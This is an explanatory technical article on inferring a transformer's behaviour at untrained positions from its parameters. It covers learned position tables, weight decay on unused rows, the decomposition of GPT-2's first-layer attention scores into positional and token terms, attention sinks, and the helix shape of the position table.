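# Inferring from its parameters what a transformer computes at positions it was never run on

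## How a transformer is told where each token is, and which positions count as unseen

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into predictions, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Its central operation, attention, compares the symbols with one another but ignores their order, so the designer has to supply the order separately. One way is to use a position table, a matrix with one learned vector, or row, for each position in the input, up to a fixed limit. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) lists BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-Neo and OPT among the language models that have one. Recent language models mostly encode position in other ways, but research on small models still uses the table. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) chose it for *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* because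 the theory of how transformers handle longer inputs is especially well developed for it.

Training exposes a model to inputs up to some maximum length, the training length. After training, the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, and they determine what the model computes on any input it can accept. So in principle one could work out from the parameters what the model will do on an input longer than any in its training, without running it on that input. The practical interest is often in length generalization, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than the training length, but one could also predict that the model will fail, and how. How well the parameters support either kind of prediction depends mostly on what the position table holds at the positions in question.

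### From tokens to predictions

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. For each vocabulary item it stores a learned vector, the token's embedding. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $p_i$ for row $i$ of the position table. The model adds the two:

$$x_i = e_i + p_i$$

*KERPLE* (2022), a paper on position encodings for longer inputs, states the same rule. The word "cat" contributes the same $e$ at position 3 and at position 300, and only $p$ differs. A GPT-2-style model uses the position table only in this sum.

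Each position has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as $x_i$, and every layer adds to it. Each layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

An attention head has three learned matrices. It multiplies the vector at position $i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector at each position $j$ by $W_K$ and $W_V$ to get a key and a value. The score between the two positions is the dot product of the query and the key:

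$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top M x_j, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K$$

$M$ is the head's query-key matrix. Implementations usually divide the score by a constant, which $M$ can absorb. The token at query position $i$ attends to the token at key position $j$, and $d = i - j$ is the distance between them. In GPT-style models, a causal mask prevents each head from attending to tokens after the query, so $j \leq i$.

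The softmax function converts a query's scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \leq i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

With three keys and scores of 2, 0 and 0, about 79% of the attention goes to the first key and the other two split the rest. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted average of the values, multiplied in most implementations by one more fixed matrix, and the model adds it to the residual stream at that position. The MLP then adds $B\,\psi(Ax + b)$, where $A$, $B$ and $b$ are learned and $\psi$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into one number per vocabulary item, and these numbers are the model's prediction of the next token.

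Most models also include LayerNorm, which rescales each vector by its own standard deviation before a layer reads it:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. LayerNorm complicates any analysis of position, because the divisor depends on the whole sum $e_i + p_i$, and so the token affects how much its position counts. Theorists often leave it out, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, do. Without it, the score in the first layer is

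$$s_{ij} = (e_i + p_i)^\top M (e_j + p_j)$$

and multiplying this out produces a term $p_i^\top M p_j$, the position score, which depends on the two positions and nothing else.

$M$, the value matrices and the MLPs do not depend on the length of the input. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Length Extrapolation of Transformers*, point out that without position encoding, a fixed set of transformer weights defines a function on sequences of any length. But attention then cannot detect the order of its input, except for the order a causal mask lets it recover. The position table supplies the order but also limits the length of the input.

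### Why not simply test the model on longer inputs

Running the model is the easiest way to find its output on any single long input, and also the way to check a prediction. But test runs cannot cover every input. An alphabet of two symbols gives $2^{50}$ strings of length 50, about a million billion, and twice as many of length 51. Any set of test runs samples a tiny share of these and stops at some length.

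Good behaviour on short inputs doesn't reveal which rule a model follows either, because different rules can give the same answers on all of them. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses two such rules. PARITY accepts strings of a's and b's that have an even number of a's, and PARITY$_k$ accepts only those that also have at most $k$ a's. For $k = 50$, a model that is correct on every string of up to 51 symbols could be computing either rule, because the shortest string on which they differ is a run of 52 a's.

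*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that there is no general way to compute a test length long enough to distinguish any two rules of a given complexity. The proof concerns rules written in C-RASP, a small programming language whose counting operations mirror those of a transformer, and complexity here means program size. Some restricted classes of programs do have computable bounds, but these can grow exponentially with program size.

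Trained models show the same gap between short tests and long behaviour. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add two integers. Performance on sums longer than those in training varied widely with the random initialization and the order of the training data, but performance on sums of the trained lengths did not. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports five runs for each group of tasks, and the runs differed only in initialization. On addition with reversed digits, accuracy at lengths 1 to 16, the training range for that task, rose quickly and stayed steady. At lengths 17 to 32, which the models had processed only in related tasks, results differed considerably from run to run.

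If two training runs have the same architecture, dataset and accuracy on short inputs, but only one extrapolates to long inputs, the difference must come from their parameters. This is a fairly strong reason to examine the parameters.

### What can be unseen about a position

An unseen position is a position, or a pair of positions at some distance, that the model never processed in training. Suppose a model has a position table of 1,024 rows but was trained only on inputs of at most 512 tokens, always starting at row 1. Training covered position 300. Positions 600 and 1,100 are both unseen, but position 600 has a row that no training input used, while position 1,100 has no row.

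If the developers had instead shifted each training input by a random number of places along the table, training would have used all 1,024 rows, but still no input would have contained both a query at position 900 and a key at position 100. If they had used a formula in place of the table, every position would have had an encoding from the start. One can infer different things from the parameters in each case.

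### No row for the position

A table of $N$ position vectors has no entry for $p_{N+1}$, so $x_{N+1}$ is undefined and an ordinary implementation stops with an error. The parameters define a function only on inputs of up to $N$ tokens. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as the obvious drawback of learned position vectors, since they work reasonably well on inputs close to the training lengths, but there is no trained vector to use outside that range.

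Someone who wants to run the model on longer inputs has to supply the missing row, perhaps by repeating the last one or by continuing a pattern in the table. Any prediction is then conditional on that choice, and the condition carries a lot of weight. Call the new row $v$. In a first layer without LayerNorm, the gap between the new token's scores for two earlier keys $j$ and $k$ is

$$(e_{N+1} + v)^\top M (x_j - x_k)$$

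Unless $M x_j = M x_k$, this gap can take any value, positive or negative, depending on $v$. The trained parameters alone therefore don't determine which of the two keys gets more attention. LayerNorm limits the size of the gap but usually leaves its sign undetermined.

Under a causal mask, computations at positions 1 to $N$ use nothing from position $N+1$ onwards. So whatever $v$ is, the model's outputs at positions 1 to $N$ are the same as if the input had ended at $N$, and only its outputs at later positions are in doubt.

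### A row that training never reached

Here the table extends past the training length, and the question is what the unused rows contain. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the training loss (the measure of error) responds to that parameter. If no training input extends to position $j$, then $p_j$ enters no computation, the loss does not respond to it, and its gradient is exactly zero at every step. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, state this as a formal proposition and add the effect of weight decay, a common setting that pulls parameters slightly toward zero at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, an unused row changes only by

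$$p_j \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,p_j$$

If $\lambda = 0$, the row stays at its random starting value. Otherwise, $T$ steps multiply it by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$, or about $e^{-\eta\lambda T}$. With a learning rate of 0.0006, a decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, $\eta\lambda T = 6$, so the row shrinks to $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$ of its initial size. If the learning rate varies over training, as it usually does, its sum over all the steps replaces $\eta T$. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) attributes the failure of learned tables on long sequences to rows that are still random. That is correct for training without decay, but not for a run like this one.

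In Singh and colleagues' measurements, decay shrank the unused rows, as the rule predicts, but by much more than it predicts. Their rows had 64 entries and their training inputs had at most 16 tokens. At the end of training, the unused rows had a magnitude of 8.08 without decay and 0.20 with a decay of 0.0001. But with a learning rate of 0.001 and 4,000 steps, the formula predicts a factor of $e^{-0.0004}$, which is practically no shrinkage. The difference is probably due to their optimizer, Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by its own recent magnitude. If the decay is added to the gradient, Adam scales up even a tiny pull toward zero into a step of ordinary size. AdamW, which Huang, Yang and colleagues used, applies the decay separately, so the formula should hold for it. Calculating the state of an unused row therefore requires knowing exactly how the optimizer applied decay.

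Inspecting the table is simpler, but the magnitudes of its rows don't always show where training stopped. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the used rows had a magnitude of 3.83 and the unused rows 0.20, so the boundary was clear. Without weight decay, the magnitudes were 8.18 and 8.08, too close to show the boundary on their own.

An unused row still holds numbers, so the model computes a definite output from it, but those numbers carry no information about the task. A row still at its random initial value adds an arbitrary vector, possibly as large as a trained row, to the embedding of the token there. A row near zero gives $x_j \approx e_j$. Two copies of the same token at two such positions then receive almost the same first-layer score from any query, so a head that selects keys by position has no basis for choosing between them.

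Singh and colleagues tested the consequences on a model with one layer and one head. The task was to copy the token a fixed number of places before the end of the input, from a vocabulary of 20, so guessing would score 0.05. Accuracy was 1.00 at trained lengths and about 0.07 beyond them. In a version with the target two places back, accuracy on longer inputs was 0.08 without decay and 0.10 and 0.09 at two strengths of decay, so shrinking the unused rows did not restore accuracy. Attention peaked at a fixed place inside the trained range, regardless of where the correct token was. Decay moved this peak from around position 7 on average to close to position 13 at the stronger setting.

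They also trained a somewhat more realistic model, with two layers, four heads, MLPs and LayerNorm, to output at every position the token three places back. On inputs of 24, 32 and 48 tokens, its accuracy was 0.66, 0.51 and 0.37, close to the share of positions that were trained (16 at each length, or 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33). The model kept working at the trained positions, as the causal mask implies, and fell to chance at the rest. These are small models on synthetic tasks, and a large language model might not show such a clean split between trained and untrained positions. But the untrained rows receive zero gradient whatever the model's size.

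The boundary between trained and untrained positions can be gradual. Row $j$ of the position-embedding table receives a gradient only from inputs at least $j$ tokens long. If training lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 50 and every input starts at row 1, then every input uses row 1 but only one in fifty uses row 50. *A Frustratingly Easy Improvement for Position Embeddings via Random Padding* (2023) describes this imbalance in language models fine-tuned on short passages for question answering. It proposes moving a random number of padding tokens (blank filler) from the end of the input to the front, which shifts the real tokens toward later rows. Without some such measure, the last rows within the training length may be poorly trained, which would make predictions that rely on them less reliable.

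### Trained rows at distances that never occurred

A more thorough remedy is to shift each whole input along the table by a new random offset $o$, so that an input of length $k$ uses rows $p_{1+o}$ to $p_{k+o}$. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained their models this way on inputs of length up to 50, with tables of at least 150 rows, and tested them at lengths up to 150. Training uses every row, but uses rows near the ends of the table less often. With exactly 150 rows, a 50-token input has 101 possible offsets, of which 50 cover row 75 and only one covers row 1.

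Random offsets do not increase the distance between tokens, which is at most 49 positions in a 50-token training input. Under a causal mask, a 150-token input contains 11,325 pairs of query and key (counting each token's pair with itself), and 5,050 of them, or 45%, are farther apart than any pair in training. The softmax also changes, because a late query divides its attention among up to 150 keys, compared with at most 50 in training.

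Every $p_i$ has a trained value, and so does $M$, so the parameters determine a position score such as $p_{150}^\top M p_1$ before anyone runs the model on a long input. Training never used that particular score, and nothing in ordinary training guarantees that it is small. Huang, Yang and colleagues therefore include in their theory a penalty against accidental attention between positions too far apart to occur together in training.

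The remaining problem is to understand what the model does on all inputs of a given length. Calculating the output for one long input is no different from running the model, and general statements are hard to derive from the raw parameters. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that the complete input-output map of a GPT-2-style model can be written as a program directly from its parameters, provided that a linear operation can replace each LayerNorm. But this program can be very long. For models trained to find the most frequent character in a string, it had 56 lines with one layer and four heads, and 16,201,616 lines with four layers and four heads.

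Training every row doesn't determine how a model will behave on longer inputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also used random offsets, and the architecture, random seed and choice of training checkpoint still affected how well their models did on those inputs. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports a similar limit for models that compute their position vectors from the position index. Random shifts of up to 400 places covered every position in the tests and significantly improved accuracy, but it still wasn't perfect on longer inputs, so unseen encoding values were only part of the problem. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) goes further and randomizes the encodings themselves during training. In one of its experiments, the model was trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested on lengths 41 to 500.

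### A formula in place of a table

Many models compute position information from a formula instead of looking it up in a table. The original transformer computed each position's vector from sines and cosines of the position index. Rotary encoding, which many language models now use, rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so that position affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. Either formula can be evaluated at position ten million as easily as at position ten, so there are no missing or untrained rows to fill in before making a prediction.

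Distances beyond the training length are still unseen, and an encoding that gives a value at every position does not ensure that the model behaves sensibly there. Zhao and colleagues note that the sine-and-cosine vectors extrapolate poorly, although they were proposed partly in the hope that they would extrapolate. On the copying task of Singh and colleagues, rotary encoding did much better than a learned table. With the target one place back, the rotary model's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.83 as inputs grew from 12 to 48 tokens, while the learned-table model was already near chance at the first lengths beyond its training.

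## Separating position from content in the attention scores

Multiplying out a first-layer attention score gives several parts, one of which is the position score. We can calculate the parts that involve position from the weights alone. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues did this in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) for the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 heads in its first layer. They wanted to know how the model reassembles words that its tokenizer has split, such as "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens", but the same expansion works for any model of this type.

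The formula $(e_i + p_i)^\top M (e_j + p_j)$ leaves out GPT-2's LayerNorm and the bias vectors that each head adds to its queries and keys.

### Why only the query bias matters

With biases, the query at position $i$ is $W_Q x_i + b_Q$ and the key at position $j$ is $W_K x_j + b_K$. Their dot product has four parts:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top M x_j + b_Q^\top W_K x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top b_K$$

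The last two parts do not contain $j$. For any one query they add the same number, $c_i$, to the score of every key, and the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{\exp(s_{ij} + c_i)}{\sum_{k} \exp(s_{ik} + c_i)} = \frac{e^{c_i}\exp(s_{ij})}{e^{c_i}\sum_{k} \exp(s_{ik})} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

The key bias therefore has no effect on attention, and the analyst can drop it. The query bias must stay, because it multiplies the key. It adds $u^\top x_j$ to the score of key $j$, where $u = W_K^\top b_Q$, and this amount is the same for every query. Many recent models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, have neither bias.

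### Folding most of LayerNorm into the weights

For a vector of $n$ entries ($n = 768$ in this model), one can write LayerNorm in matrix form:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{\Gamma C x}{\sigma(x)} + \beta, \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Here $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix holding the learned factors $\gamma$, $C$ subtracts the mean, and $\sigma(x)$ is the square root of the variance plus $\epsilon$. Apart from the division, the formula consists of matrix multiplications and one addition, and the head's own query and key weights can absorb them:

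$$W_Q' = W_Q \Gamma C, \qquad b_Q' = b_Q + W_Q\beta$$

The keys work the same way. Folding does not change the model's outputs. From here on, $M$ and $u$ are built from the folded weights, and the only part of LayerNorm left is the division by $\sigma$.

### The six terms

Write $\sigma_i$ for $\sigma(e_i + p_i)$. Substituting $(e_i + p_i)/\sigma_i$ for each vector and multiplying out gives the decomposition of Kamoda and colleagues:

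$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{u^\top e_j + u^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

| Term | Numerator | What the numerator depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Token–token | $e_i^\top M e_j$ | the two tokens |
| Position score | $p_i^\top M p_j$ | the two positions |
| Position–token (mixed) | $p_i^\top M e_j$ | query position, key token |
| Token–position (mixed) | $e_i^\top M p_j$ | query token, key position |
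| Token bias | $u^\top e_j$ | key token |
| Position bias | $u^\top p_j$ | key position |

A model with a query bias has two positional terms, the position score and the position bias, and an analysis of $p_i^\top M p_j$ alone misses the position bias. GPT-2 divides the whole score by 8 (the square root of 64, the number of entries in each query) before the softmax, so a key whose raw score is 8 higher than another's gets $e$, or about 2.7, times as much attention.

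A small example shows how the terms combine. Let every vector have two entries, the first for content and the second for position, and leave out LayerNorm and the division by 8. (With only two entries, LayerNorm would reduce almost every vector to one of two values.) Let "cat" be $(1, 0)$, let "dog" be $(-1, 0)$, and let $p_j = (0, j)$. The head has

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = (-1,\ 0.5)$$

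For the input "cat dog cat" and the query at position 3, the terms are:

| Term | Key 1 (cat) | Key 2 (dog) | Key 3 (cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token–token | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Position score | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Both mixed terms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token bias | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Position bias | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The softmax gives about 96% of the attention to key 3. The two positional terms add up to 2, 4 and 6, rising by 2 for each step closer to the query. Because the mixed terms are zero, this increase is the same whatever the tokens are.

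If the top right entry of $M$ changes from 0 to −2, the position score and both bias terms stay the same, but the token–position term becomes −2, −4 and −6 when the query is "cat". This exactly cancels the positional terms, so a "cat" query has no preference for near keys. When the query is "dog", the token–position term is +2, +4 and +6, so the preference doubles to 4 per step. Someone who calculated only the positional terms would wrongly predict a gain of 2 per step for both words.

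### How separate position and content are in GPT-2

The position table and the token embeddings of GPT-2 occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. A singular value decomposition ranks the directions in a matrix by how much of the matrix each one accounts for. About 30 of the 768 directions account for nearly all of the position table. The token embeddings spread over many more, and the main position directions are mostly those that account for the least of the token embeddings. Much of this separation is visible in the raw coordinates. The position vectors are concentrated on roughly 40 of the 768 entries, where the token embeddings vary relatively little from one token to the next. Kamoda and colleagues report that the covariance between a token embedding and a position row is on average 46 times smaller, in absolute value, than the variance of a token embedding.

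There is an exception. Although the token embeddings vary little on the position coordinates, their average there is often far from zero, so the average token embedding $\bar{e}$ does overlap with the position directions. It helps to split it off:

$$e_i^\top M p_j = \bar{e}^\top M p_j + (e_i - \bar{e})^\top M p_j$$

The first part is the same for every query token, so we can group it with the positional terms. Only the second part makes the preference for certain positions depend on the query token.

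Orthogonal embeddings do not guarantee small mixed terms. In the example above, tokens and positions were perfectly orthogonal, but one entry of $M$ was enough to connect them. The size of the mixed terms depends on whether $M$ keeps the two subspaces apart, which can differ from head to head. Kamoda and colleagues tested this by running the first layer on text. They removed one term at a time from the scores, recomputed the attention and measured the change with the KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the two heads they discuss in detail, the mixed terms contributed less than the other four.

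That supports a purely positional analysis of those heads on ordinary text. Particular tokens could still have large mixed terms, since rare tokens hardly affect an average. One could look for them without any text by calculating $e^\top M p_j$ for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and each position, and checking how much the result varies between tokens. If the variation is large, the head has no single positional preference, and any projection to longer inputs has to specify the query token.

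### The division that remains

The positional terms still change somewhat with the words because of the remaining divisors. The key's divisor $\sigma_j$ scales all the terms for key $j$. The query's divisor $\sigma_i$ scales four of the terms but not the two bias terms, so it changes the size of those four relative to the bias terms. Kamoda and colleagues found that rare tokens have embeddings with higher variance (the rank correlation between a token's frequency and its variance was −0.63). Higher variance gives a larger divisor, so a table row tends to contribute less when it is added to a rare word's embedding.

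An analyst can keep the division exactly, replace it with an average or fine-tune the model until it no longer needs it.

Keeping it is practical in the first layer, because $\sigma$ depends only on one token and one position. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes about 51 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can calculate them all. Since the covariance between embeddings and rows is small, the approximation

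$$\sigma(e + p)^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(e) + \mathrm{Var}(p) + \epsilon$$

should also be close, and it needs only one number per token and one per position. The price of exactness is that each positional term becomes a range of values. Kamoda and colleagues accordingly plotted the position score three times, using the average, the smallest and the largest divisor that any vocabulary item produces at each key position.

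Freezing the divisor at an average gives a single value for each pair of positions but loses some accuracy. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) reports that the standard deviation varies little between inputs except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, where it tends to be much larger. Heimersheim used a second constant for those cases. Freezing every LayerNorm at once still broke the model beyond repair, but freezing only the divisors in the first layer's scores is a much milder approximation.

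Holding the divisor fixed also hides part of a component's effect, because the component contributes to the divisor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this at the final LayerNorm of GPT-2 small. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the output with the divisor fixed, then compared it with the effect of removing the head's contribution and recalculating the divisor. The estimates were off by 49% of the average effect. That figure doesn't carry over to first-layer scores, but the same problem applies to the six terms. They add up to the score exactly, yet deleting $p_j$ from the model would do more than remove the terms that contain it, because $\sigma_j$ would change too.

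The third option is to fine-tune the division away. Heimersheim replaced the divisors with constants a few at a time and let the model adjust after each change, using about 500 million tokens and two hours on one graphics processor. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the resulting model had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 that he fine-tuned in the same way with LayerNorm in place. On a second collection the gap was 0.05, which he estimates is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2:

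| Model | Extra loss without LayerNorm (OpenWebText) |
|---|---|
| Small | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.025 |
| Large | 0.014 |
| XL | 0.025 |

Average loss understates how much removing LayerNorm changes a model. All the models without LayerNorm were overconfident, and the XL version failed badly on a very small number of sequences from another dataset. Fine-tuning also alters the position table and the query-key matrices, the parameters under study. A prediction derived from the new weights therefore applies to the new model, and one would have to check separately whether it holds for the original.

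For first-layer scores there is little reason to accept either drawback, since calculating the exact divisor takes little computation. The other options become attractive in later layers, where $\sigma$ depends on everything the model has computed so far.

### How GPT-2's first layer comes to prefer near tokens

Once they had the divisors, Kamoda and colleagues could plot the positional terms for every head without running the model. They discuss heads 1 and 7 (counting from 0) in detail.

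In both heads the position bias, $u^\top p_j/\sigma_j$, rises almost steadily with $j$ apart from the ends of the table. A term that rises with the key's absolute position may seem to have little to do with distance, but under a causal mask it works as a distance penalty. Suppose it is roughly $a + bj$, with $b$ positive. Since $j = i - d$,

$$a + bj = (a + bi) - bd$$

The part in parentheses is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it, leaving a penalty of $b$ for each step of distance. ALiBi, which uses no position table, hard-codes a penalty of this form. GPT-2 learned a similar one during training, and that penalty comes entirely from the query bias.

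For a query at position 500, the position score $p_i^\top M p_j/(\sigma_i\sigma_j)$ instead rises and falls in waves as $j$ changes, which fits the helix-like curve that the rows of the table trace. It is also high for keys close to the query. Together, the linear term and the waves give the nearest keys the highest scores. After the softmax, attention concentrates on those keys and the waves almost vanish, because keys further back score too low to receive much weight, even at the crest of a wave.

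The two heads differ more in what they do with content:

| | Head 1 | Head 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of token–token term in a sample of tokens | −47 to 127 | −35 to 31 |
| Keys it favours | copies of the query token | tokens that form a word or name with the query token |
| Score for picking out common two-token sequences (0.5 is chance) | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Rank correlation of token bias with token frequency | −0.31 | −0.68 |

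Of the 12 heads, head 7 scored highest for picking out common two-token sequences and head 5 scored lowest, at 0.29. The negative correlations mean that rare tokens get extra attention from every query, especially in head 7.

Kamoda and colleagues then compared the positional prediction with the first layer's actual attention on OpenWebText, for queries at position 500. The two were similar in head 7 but differed in head 1, which they attributed to the token–token term. Head 1's position score stays within a range of about 40 units over most of the table, while its token–token term can exceed 100 when the key repeats the query token. After division by 8, the position score has a range of about 5, while the token–token term can add more than 12, and adding 12 multiplies attention by over 160,000. Head 1's positional terms are as exact as head 7's, but they don't predict its attention on their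 own. So before projecting a head's positional preference to longer inputs, one should compare the size of its positional terms with the spread of its token terms, which can also be computed from the weights.

### The two ends of the table

Most rows of GPT-2's position table have about the same variance, but the first row's is exceptionally high and the last row's is exceptionally low.

Kamoda and colleagues use the high variance to explain why the first layer can give extra attention to the first token. Before division by $\sigma$, the positional contribution at that key is negative, so a large $\sigma$ brings it closer to zero and above the contributions of other keys. For example, if two keys both had a raw value of −6 and their divisors were 1 and 3, their scores would be −6 and −2. As the input gets longer, however, the linear term raises the scores of tokens near the query, and in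 some heads these overtake the first token. The effect of length on this part of the first layer's attention can therefore be derived from the weights.

The explanation doesn't extend to the rest of the model. Deeper layers of GPT-2 attend far more to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) trace this pattern to a different combination of parameters. They examined layers 4 to 11 of the same 124-million-parameter model on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each. On average, tokens in the second half of an input gave 56% of their attention to the first position. When they expanded the scores, the query-bias term, $u^\top x_j$ in the notation used here, was unusually large at that position. The first layer's MLP turns $p_1$ into a vector with extreme values on three coordinates, and $u$ is also large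 on those coordinates in most later heads.

They then changed one component at a time:

| Change | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 25.1% |
| Use $p_2$ in place of $p_1$ | 1.7% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 56.1% |
| Swap the MLP-processed forms of $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the MLP's output | 3.5% |
| Swap the raw $p_1$ and $p_2$ components in the same output | 55.7% |

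The sink depends almost entirely on the row $p_1$ and hardly at all on the first token. But it depends on $p_1$ after the MLP has transformed it, which a first-layer expansion cannot show. The query bias accounts for only a little over half of the effect. LayerNorm isn't essential to the sink either. Baroni and colleagues found that the first token attracts at least 30% of the attention in 55% of heads with LayerNorm and in 45% without it.

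The last row is a real example of the untrained row discussed earlier. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and under a causal mask, row 1,024 affects only the model's output at position 1,024. That output predicts token 1,025, which no training input contained, so the row should have received no gradient. Kamoda and colleagues suspect this is why its variance is low. In the first head, the position scores (without the division by $\sigma$) form nearly identical curves for queries at the four positions before 1,024, but the curve for a query at position 1,024 is flat and close to zero.

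## The shape of learned position tables and how to add rows to them

Apart from the first and last, the rows of GPT-2's position table lie along a smooth curve. Running the model at position 1,025 requires deciding how that curve continues.

### The helix

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied principal component analysis to the table, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the smallest GPT-2, three directions out of 768 account for about 90% of the variance between rows. Plotted along those three directions, the rows form a helix. As the position increases, the vector turns steadily in a plane and also drifts along a third direction:

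$$p_i \approx c + r\cos(\omega i)\,u_1 + r\sin(\omega i)\,u_2 + h\,i\,u_3$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $r$ is the radius, $\omega$ is the angle turned per place and $h$ is the drift per place. The curve completes a turn every $2\pi/\omega$ places, which is its period.

Yedidia compared nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford. All but OpenAI's largest, GPT-2 XL, have a clear helix. Stanford's helices have more turns and are less regular, and three directions account for less of their variance. In OpenAI's models, roughly the first 100 rows stray from the curve and lie further apart than later ones. Without those first rows, three directions account for substantially more of the variance. The blog post *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* reports the same helix in a much smaller model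 with two layers and no MLPs. In that model, the dot product between two rows falls as they get further apart and then oscillates, as expected of a rotation.

The remaining 10% of the variance may matter more than its size suggests. If the main rotation has a period of 500 positions, and another component has a period of 50 and a tenth of the radius, the second component has only 1% of the variance of the first but moves just as far from one position to the next. A head that distinguishes a token from its immediate neighbour could rely on the second component as much as on the main helix. This may be part of the reason GPT-2's table uses about 30 directions when three capture most of the variance.

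### The lengths of the rows

After the first 100 rows or so, the row norms (lengths) vary only moderately. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) plots them for the small, medium and large GPT-2 models. The norms in the two-layer model also fall at first and then level off.

Nobody seems to have established why the early rows are longer. The post on the two-layer model suggests they might get more training. A causal mask creates this kind of asymmetry even if every training input fills the table, because row 1 can influence all 1,024 predictions, while row 1,000 can influence only the last 25.

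Gibson notes that stable norms reduce LayerNorm's interference between position and content. Because token embeddings are nearly orthogonal to the rows (the highest cosine similarity Gibson reports is 0.15), a row affects LayerNorm's divisor almost only through its norm. If that norm is about the same at every position, the divisor depends almost entirely on the token. An added row should therefore have about the same norm as the trained ones. For example, if the token embedding and the trained rows all have norm 3, a new row of norm 6 raises the norm of the sum from about 4.2 to 6.7. The divisor grows in proportion, which shrinks the token's contribution to its scores by more than a third.

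### Smooth positional averages in later layers

Later layers have no position table, but one can measure something similar by averaging their activations. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the vector $h_{c,t}$ that a layer produces at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

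The first part, $\mu$, is the average over all texts and positions. The positional average $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains. At the input, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is essentially row $t$ of the table with the average row subtracted. In later layers, it is what the model has turned that row into.

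Song and Zhong ran GPT-2 on thousands of texts of 512 tokens. The positional averages formed a smooth, low-dimensional curve in nearly every layer. They estimated that the curve had 15 dimensions at the input and around 10 in most later layers. To measure smoothness, they computed the dot products between all pairs of positional averages and broke the resulting matrix down into frequencies. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for over 99% of the matrix. The curve stayed smooth when they ran GPT-2 on computer code, which differs from its training text.

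The positional averages become less prominent toward the end of the model. Song and Zhong measured the ratio of their largest singular value to that of all the activations together, which fell from 1.00 at the input to 0.97 after layer 8, 0.63 after layer 10 and 0.08 after the last layer. They also found that activations after the first layer are nearly orthogonal to those at the input, so each layer apparently rebuilds a smooth curve from the one it receives, rather than inheriting the input's curve through the residual stream. An added row far from the trained curve may therefore cause problems well beyond the first layer's attention scores.

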